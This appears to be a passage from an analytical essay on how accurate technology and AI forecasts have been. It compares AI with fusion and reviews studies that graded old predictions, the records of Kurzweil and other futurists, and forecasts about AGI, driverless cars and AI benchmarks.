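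Those customers don't yet pay enough to cover the cost. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. If investors lose patience, AI could face the kind of funding shortage that slowed fusion.

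Fusion has a clearer goal than AGI. Michigan Engineering's *New energy* (2023) recounts that on the night of NIF's success in 2022, Annie Kritcher, who designed the experiment, opened a message that read "I think we just got gain". To check, her colleagues needed only to compare the energy released with the energy of the lasers. OpenAI could make no comparable measurement to determine whether Astra was AGI.

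| Feature | Fusion | AI | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one experiment | About $1 billion for an impressive machine | Similar for a leading model, far less for a small test | AI, for small tests |
| Length of one experiment | Years to build each new machine | Days for a small test, months for a large model | AI |
| Revenue from partial success | Very little | Large, but less than companies are spending | AI |
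| Measurable threshold | Triple product and Q | None that researchers accept | Fusion |
| Agreement on the goal | Affordable electricity | Definitions of AGI differ | Fusion |

AI may well move faster than fusion because its experiments are cheap and quick and it earns revenue early. It may well also be harder to forecast, because it lacks fusion's clear threshold, which mostly helps people see how much progress they have made. AI may also speed up its own development. A reader of Heninger's post pointed out that AI can help to build better AI, whereas a fusion company can get the electricity it needs from any source.

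Heninger was more interested in how the two industries behave. AI companies race each other, but most fusion companies with academic roots cooperate, and CFS lets competitors use the magnet material that made its own design possible. He sometimes wonders whether a race would have brought fusion more government money, as competition with the Soviet Union did for the Moon landings. The reader suspected that cooperation would end once fusion clearly worked, because AI researchers had also cooperated until GPT-3 convinced many of them that their goals were achievable. Heninger disagreed, and predicted that after SPARC exceeded Q = 5, CFS would still be supplying, or planning to supply, at least three other fusion start-ups. We can't yet tell whether racing speeds up AI progress or mostly makes companies keep their ideas to themselves.

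These differences make fusion's delays a poor reason to expect AGI to be late, but they aren't a good reason to expect it soon. Developers of self-driving cars also had quick software experiments and eager investors, and they still missed many target dates. If AGI depends on a missing idea, researchers may learn little more from 48 attempts with the wrong kind of model than from three.

### Using a single historical case

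Comparing AI to fission instead of fusion leads to the opposite conclusion. A working reactor came only nine years after Rutherford dismissed atomic power, because of one unplanned discovery. By that analogy, AGI could be one experiment away. Flight is an equally encouraging comparison, since it came soon after Wilbur Wright's pessimistic forecast.

Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, compares the hope of reaching AGI to believing that better and better aeroplanes will eventually become a time machine. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same case. *Explain that Stuff* argues that Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was correct in at least one sense, because nuclear power has proved hugely expensive and politically controversial. On that reading, fission is a warning that AGI may be unaffordable, rather than a reason to expect it soon.

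A forecaster who relies on a historical case should name a cause of delay that the two technologies share. Saying that both are difficult doesn't identify a cause. One cause of delay in fusion is that each attempt needs a machine that takes ten years to build, but this doesn't apply to most AI research. AI and fusion may both be delayed by unexpected obstacles at each larger scale, and someone who wants to use fusion as a warning would do better to argue for that.

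She should also choose her cases before she knows how they turned out. That is hard with famous examples, so she could pick a past year and include everything serious people were promising then. A list for 1955 would include Bhabha's prediction about fusion and the Dartmouth proposal for AI. That year the White House also announced that the United States would launch satellites, British engineers were building a nuclear power station at Calder Hall, and the US Air Force was working on a nuclear-powered bomber. The power station was running the next year, and an American satellite was in orbit by early 1958. The bomber never flew on nuclear power, and fusion and AI took much longer than people had hoped. These are still only the promises people remember, so a better sample would be every entry in a list published in 1955.

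Finally, she should count the cases that point the other way. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next technology will succeed as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n past cases. Suppose that success means arriving within 20 years of a prominent prediction. Counting only fusion gives 1/3, counting only fission gives 2/3, and counting both gives 1/2, the same as with no cases. With 100 cases, of which 30 succeeded, the rule gives 30.4%, and adding fusion lowers that only to 30.1%.

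## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have graded every entry they could in whole lists of old predictions. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 89%. Most of that spread comes from differences in which forecasts they graded and what they counted as success, so none of the figures can serve as a general base rate for technology forecasts.

### Four collections of old forecasts

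The best-known list of technology forecasts appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 (roughly, "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45 of the 100 passed. About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were accurate, compared with less than about half in other fields.

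In 2013 Fye and colleagues published a study of about 300 technology forecasts that each gave a year. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

Open Philanthropy then paid the firm behind that study to look at longer forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, which covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The documents contained 761 forecasts clear enough to grade, and Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of 435. The success rate was 35% overall and 37% for technology.

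The best results come from military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 that five authors or groups had made in the 1990s or in 2000. One source was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

| Study | Forecasts | How far ahead | Graders | What counted as success | Result |
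|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Eight outside experts | Average rating of 2 or lower | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to about 20 years | The firm's analysts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | The firm's analysts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20 to 30 years | Ten Army scientists | A fully tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, in any developed country | 76% |

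### One late device, several grades

If someone predicted a device for 2000 and it arrived in 2010, the forecast was wrong when judged strictly by its date, but it was right that the device was possible.

The 30% rule allows an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so the grade depends on when the forecast was made. If a device was predicted for 2000 but didn't go on sale until 2010, a forecast made in 1990 fails because it was allowed an error of only three years. One from 1967 was allowed 9.9 years and just fails, while one from 1960 was allowed 12 and succeeds. Albright's graders, working in about 2002, would presumably have marked the device "Not Yet", which counted against the forecaster, but they could have marked it a success ten years later. Kott and Perconti would have accepted a fully tested system from 1999, even if nobody could buy one until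 2010.

Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main statistical analysis, 236 (56%) came true at some point, but only 152 (36%) did so within the allowed time. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether forecasters can tell what is possible, and the lower one for judging whether their dates can be relied on.

Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That is true of the 236 events that happened, which are the only ones with a date to compare with the prediction. Most of the other 187 forecasts were of things that hadn't happened when the analysts checked, and any date predicted for one of those was too early by an unknown number of years. Including them would make the forecasters look considerably more optimistic.

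The 30% rule also makes distant forecasts easier to get right, because the window is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year one. That may be why Mullins found no drop in accuracy with distance, with 34% success at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. Fye and colleagues used the same rule but found only 14% success beyond ten years, so the rule can't explain the difference between the studies. The two studies graded different documents. Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and their success rates varied widely. In one NASA report, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. A climate report had only 15 forecasts, so a different result for one of them would have changed its success rate by seven percentage points. With so few documents, swapping one or two could change the overall result a lot.

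Giving credit for partly realised predictions also raises accuracy scores. Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered, and may then revise their own answers. When officials later reviewed the early surveys, they counted roughly two thirds of the predicted developments as at least partly realised, but a much smaller share as fully realised.

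Kott and Perconti scored 81 forecasts in three ways. The average mark was 0.76, 81% of the forecasts got at least half marks, and 89% pointed to a field where researchers had made significant advances and were still investing. The last measure is too generous. It would count Bhabha's 1955 prediction of controlled fusion within two decades as correct, because fusion researchers have made significant advances and governments are still funding them.

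### Vague forecasts and easy ones

Graders often have to decide what a forecaster meant. In 1964 a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins points out that the bazooka, which fits that description, was introduced in 1942. The analysts grading the forecast assumed they had misunderstood it, since the experts were unlikely to have predicted something that already existed.

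Some of the military forecasts look nearly as safe. A book published in 2000 forecast that a tank munition would be laser-guided. The graders could count technology from any country, and Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles through their guns since the 1980s. Other forecasts were that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available. Knowing what won't work is useful, but a forecaster can collect many successes by predicting that difficult things won't happen. Kott and Perconti cite for comparison a study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 predictions held up after 30 years. Half of the 18 were predictions that something would not occur.

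A forecaster's accuracy score can depend more on the mix of easy and hard predictions than on her skill. A forecaster who gets 90% of easy predictions right and 10% of hard ones would score 42% on a set of 40 easy and 60 hard predictions. She would score 74% on a set of 80 easy and 20 hard ones, although her skill is the same.

Kott and Perconti may also have been unfair to their forecasters by rewording what they wrote. When an author had written that a technology was possible if research went well, they changed this to a statement that it would be available by 2020. They wanted the statements to be comparable, but the change turned some careful remarks into bold ones. Kott and Perconti are also civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory. The Army pays for long-range research, and they concluded that long-range forecasts are useful for planning it. All ten graders were Army employees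 too. This doesn't show that the graders were too lenient, but graders with no stake in Army research would have been more convincing.

When graders' marks are averaged, a forecast can fail even if most graders thought it had come true. If five of Albright's eight graders gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, for "Not Yet", the average was about 2.4 and the forecast failed. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, the average was 2 and it passed, although only half the panel thought it had come true.

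Even counting the predictions is difficult. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had LLMs find and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in repeated runs. A more consistent model found 15 in the run he reported, and human readers had found 14. Of the ten predictions he could match between those two lists, the model gave seven the same grade as the humans did, and it was generally harsher. Spicer thinks this could make it inexpensive to check many more forecasters. Using LLMs would also let researchers grade one set of forecasts under several rules to see how much the scores depend on the rule.

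### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

By 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Some readers replied that people are hopeless at predicting anything so far ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) was his response. He had asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction.

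Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Arb then marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky excluded the in-between group from his success rates, which would be lower if all of those predictions counted as failures.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the third group | Success rate if the third group failed |
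|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their telephone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke's predictions were solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's were bad. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would build a time machine. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

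The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. In a forum post titled *Dan Luu*, Linch (2022) summarises his argument that the record of futurists is "overall quite bad" and that this counts against today's long-range predictions too. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he couldn't pick only the ones who had failed. Most had been too vague to score, or had made too few predictions whose dates had passed. He gave accuracy rates for three: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku.

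Luu graded more strictly than Arb. He counted near misses as misses and would have excluded some predictions that Arb marked as clearly right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another said only that something "may well" happen, so nothing could have proved it wrong. Luu was right to object to these, but removing them wouldn't bring Clarke's 40% close to Kaku's 3%.

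The rest of the difference probably comes from whose predictions each study covered. Luu's futurists were famous for predicting dramatic change, and people who predict modest change seldom become famous futurists, whereas Karnofsky's writers also made many ordinary remarks about rockets and computers. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything interesting about the distant future with a reasonable chance of being right, and Arb's results suggest that some can. Luu was asking a different question, whether to trust professional futurists, and his results suggest that one shouldn't.

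Luu also looked for people who had done better. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine gradable predictions about his industry over the next several years. About half were right on a strict reading, and seven or eight on a generous one. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had foreseen in some detail how the internet would develop. Luu attributes their success to deep knowledge of the subject and honesty about past mistakes. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that he chose these examples from memory because he already thought they had been right. Steve Ballmer also knew the computer industry well, yet he said the iPhone had no chance of getting a significant share of the market.

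A perfect forecasting record isn't necessarily impressive. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. Someone who follows that strategy will hardly ever predict a breakthrough before it is nearly certain.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree more about past forecasters' confidence than about their accuracy. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, but thinks they most likely expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. About 45 did, so they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they still knew something. A reader can often correct for overconfidence. If 45% of a forecaster's near-certain predictions come true, the reader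 can give the next one a 45% chance, provided it is about as difficult as the earlier ones.

Karnofsky used futurists' track record to argue that forecasts of very powerful AI deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. This is reasonable for Asimov, who got 10 of his 21 clearly resolved difficult predictions right, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17, or about 6%. A 6% chance of a transformed world might still be worth preparing for, but the reason would be the high stakes rather than futurists' record.

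### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil's scores depend heavily on who grades them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, one of the five cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine, contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. In his own review, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct and another 12 essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 2009 predictions too. According to Karnofsky, they rated about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Armstrong's list had 172 entries, a different number from Kurzweil's, because the two men divided the text differently. This choice can change the score. If a paragraph contains one correct claim and three wrong ones that all depend on the same mistake, grading each claim separately gives a score of 25%, while grading the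 paragraph as one prediction may give anything from 0 to 100%.

Readers discussed other reasons for the gap in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, where Armstrong posted the results. When Kurzweil wrote that people do something in 2009, he might have meant that everybody does it, that it is common, or that somebody somewhere has done it. One reader suggested that misunderstandings would tend to hurt Kurzweil's score, because most claims that a grader reads into a prediction by mistake will be false. That is a fair point in his defence, but he also knew which reading would make each prediction come true, and he had a reputation to protect.

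Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers gave about 3,100 grades to 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the grades were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". One prediction was that phone calls would include three-dimensional images lifelike enough to fool people into thinking the caller was in the room.

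Luu objected that these are percentages of grades, not of predictions. Kurzweil did badly on either calculation. Averaging the grades for each prediction leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions clearly true, but it also leaves only 32 (30%) clearly false, compared with 52% of the grades. Averaging moves scores towards the middle whenever graders disagree, so it reduces the number of both clear successes and clear failures.

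Luu's 7% score for Kurzweil comes from a different list, on which 4 of 59 predictions came true. Wikipedia's editors compiled the list and may have preferred his more striking predictions. Luu also noticed that Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. Mostly safe predictions came true in this sample, which weakens the defence that a low score is respectable for someone so bold. That defence works only if some of his bold predictions came true.

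### Trends and experts

Fye and colleagues concluded that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen and that experts were best at predicting whether it would. The first conclusion has held up better than the second. In Mullins's report, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert forecasts. The experts also did worse at predicting whether something would happen at all. In the main analysis, 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) came true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts (67%).

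This comparison reflects differences in the questions as well as the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, an early Delphi study, and the trend forecasts came from three documents, mainly about space technology and the growth of cities. Urban population changes slowly, and demographers could already count many of the people who would be adults in 2000. RAND's experts had to consider questions such as whether there would be a general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. If the two groups had swapped questions, the experts might well have been more accurate than the trend forecasters.

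Mullins claims that every method beat an uninformed guess, but her figures don't support this for experts. She estimated that guessing dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, and experts succeeded 17% of the time in the main analysis. Her test could show only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so the finding that experts weren't clearly worse doesn't mean they were better.

Two separate studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others, which makes this finding more secure. Albright's graders rated forecasts about computing and communication highly. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, but 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. They calculated that a gap this large was unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts about weapons that fire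 at a visible target scored only 0.50.

Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see computers and communications getting steadily better and cheaper. As with Moore's law, a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing which inventions would keep it going. Kott and Perconti are more cautious and say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious. Information technology also has some practical advantages. For example, copying a program costs a company almost nothing, whereas it has to make new armour for every tank.

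Extending a trend works less well for predicting something the trend doesn't measure. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. Kurzweil was too optimistic about the trend itself when he predicted in 2001 that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. He wrote that people were gaining almost half a year annually, but the gain in the United States was closer to 0.2 years.

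### How many of these forecasts needed a breakthrough

None of these researchers recorded which forecasts required a method that nobody had when the forecaster wrote. The published examples suggest that most of the successful forecasts did not. Albright's four highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. By 1967 companies had been using computers for more than a decade, a satellite had relayed television across the Atlantic, and lasers were seven years old. Kahn and Wiener's suggestion that "light pipes" might carry communications had a theoretical basis, although nobody had yet made the glass. A year earlier, Charles Kao and George Hockham had calculated how clear a glass fibre would have to be to carry signals over useful distances. A team at the glass company Corning made a fibre that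 clear in 1970.

The four lowest-rated forecasts are more varied. Two were about human hibernation, which nobody knew how to achieve and nobody has achieved since. The third was about using nuclear explosions for mining and excavation. People already knew how to do this, since the United States had blown a crater about 100 metres deep in Nevada in 1962. It failed because it spread radioactive fallout and few people wanted it near them. The fourth was cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. So a forecast can fail because a necessary idea is missing, or because the technology would be too expensive or harmful to use.

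Kahn and Wiener made a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, some of which would have been real breakthroughs, including "true" artificial intelligence and practical fusion power. Neither of those had arrived by 2000. These possibilities weren't among the 100 forecasts Albright graded, so they don't affect the 45%. Kahn and Wiener gave the list even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser calculates that this means anything from 17% to 83%, a range so wide that it would be hard to call the forecast wrong whatever happened.

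One of the six panels in RAND's 1964 report dealt with scientific breakthroughs, so the report may come closest to a test of such forecasts. Mullins counted 11 successes among 61 forecasts from the whole report, or 18%. She didn't score the panels separately, and the others covered subjects such as automation, space and weapons. So the low score is a reason for caution about the dates experts predict in general, but only weak evidence about forecasts of breakthroughs.

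Arb's difficulty ratings might also help. The three writers made 25 predictions about technology itself that had a definite date and that Arb rated as above trend, oddly detailed or without any trend to go on. Eleven were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous or near misses. But a difficult prediction isn't necessarily a predicted breakthrough. Asimov's telephone with a screen wasn't a new idea in 1964, since visitors to that year's World's Fair in New York could make video calls on a machine from the Bell telephone company. He deserves credit for seeing that people would read on it, but it didn't require a fundamental scientific discovery.

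The 80% success rate for computing can mislead when used to judge a forecast about AI, because it describes forecasts that mostly extended what engineers were already doing. It might be a reasonable starting point for a prediction that computing will keep getting cheaper, but not for a prediction that somebody will find a new way for machines to learn, even though both are about computers.

The studies also leave out breakthroughs that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for the wrong one. In 1983 the chemist Kary Mullis thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way to make billions of copies of a piece of DNA, and it transformed biology within a few years. Omitting PCR from a list of predictions written in 1967 would not have lowered the list's score.

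None of the four studies started with a list of what was invented and checked how much of it forecasters had foreseen, so their success rates don't measure how often an important breakthrough takes forecasters by surprise. Suppose a forecaster makes eight predictions, and over the next 30 years ten major inventions appear, four of which she predicted. Graders would give her a success rate of 50%, although she missed six of the ten inventions.

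## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Old technology forecasts can usually be checked against whether the technology arrived. By most accounts AGI hasn't, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in the forecasts themselves. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for an AI about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. He would have recorded Sutskever's 5 to 20 years as 12.

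### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 forecasts to experts, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 forecasts (39%) they attributed to non-experts. A graph of how many years away the experts put AI looked almost the same as the graph for non-experts, and both resembled a graph of 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts knew more than anyone else about when AI would arrive, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

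The comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached a date, where the entry "expert authority" seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on expert intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. Exactly 62 forecasts had this entry, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistaken these for the forecasts made by experts. An AI researcher who backed a date with a calculation therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's hunch could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups.

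Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field, using an edited version of the data.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show whether their expertise made them more accurate.

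Some of the original findings still hold. Forecasters often disagreed by 50 years, and a date 10 to 25 years away was still a common choice in every group except "others". Armstrong and Sotala had also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and that result didn't depend on the misread column.

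The resemblance to failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 22 years, so the failed forecasts were bound to include some with short predicted waits. The forecasters also weren't independent of one another. In a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

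### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced well-known predictions to their original sources to check whether researchers had promised human-level machines as often as people say. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it.

The Dartmouth proposal predicted a "significant advance" on only "one or more" of the problems it listed, and it gave no date for a machine with human abilities. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that could prove theorems in logic, so a generous grader might call the prediction correct. Armstrong and colleagues judged it very wrong because the problems turned out to be much harder than the proposal had implied. For example, it took until about 2020 for computers to write fluent English on almost any subject.

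Simon made bolder claims in a 1957 talk. He said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date. He also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the talk.

In his most famous sentence, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant AGI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. But in the economic sense of the term, people could have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing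 to him. The context therefore softens Simon's prediction about employment more than his prediction about technology, which was plainly wrong in 1980.

Another famous quotation may be false. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, including Alan Turing's first name. But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

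By 1972 the optimists were a minority. A survey that year asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the most pessimistic group was right. John McCarthy, who co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

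After 1973, few experts thought human-level AI was realistic within the next few decades. Companies became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, which were programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. People who say that AI researchers have always promised AGI in 20 years are mostly describing what a few prominent people said over about 17 years.

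### Radiologists, driverless cars and computer code

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, choose which scans to do and carry out procedures, so even a program that read every scan perfectly would not have made them unnecessary.

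Companies working on driverless cars made similar mistakes. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. The next month Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

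Ford shut down its driverless-car venture in 2022, Americans kept their cars, and Tesla didn't launch a small robotaxi service until 2025. But Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Ford was therefore about right on when such a car could work somewhere, but the forecasters who expected driverless cars to be common everywhere were much too early.

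In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whether he meant his own company or the whole industry, and the dispute over his forecast is about which he meant. That autumn he said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Critics had taken him to mean code in general, and nobody has shown that AI was writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025.

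Even the narrow reading is doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The figure leaves out drafts that engineers threw away. "Over 80%" is an odd way to describe "essentially all", though it could mean 90%, and May was two months after Amodei's twelve months had ended. He was still much closer than someone who expected little change, since the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

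Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests allowing six to 18 months when the leader of an AI company says that something will happen in six. He bases this on only 18 months of progress, and Musk's robotaxi forecasts would still have been wrong with this correction.

### Mathematics and coding tests

Forecasters have, by contrast, underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. *AI forecasting one year in* reviews a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group started in August 2021 to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters expected AI to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of school competition problems, by June 2022, but it solved about 50%. The forecasters were too optimistic about only one benchmark, which tested whether a program could still recognise pictures that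 had been subtly altered to fool it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a forecasting tournament. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

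| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better LLMs produced all four results, so the forecasters probably made one large misjudgement rather than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

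Experts underestimated AI progress again in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15, or 33%, soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI could already solve. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the organisers keep changing the problems.

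Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. That August he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. Second, he misjudged the shape of the curve. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the same growth rate would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. This rule must fail at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

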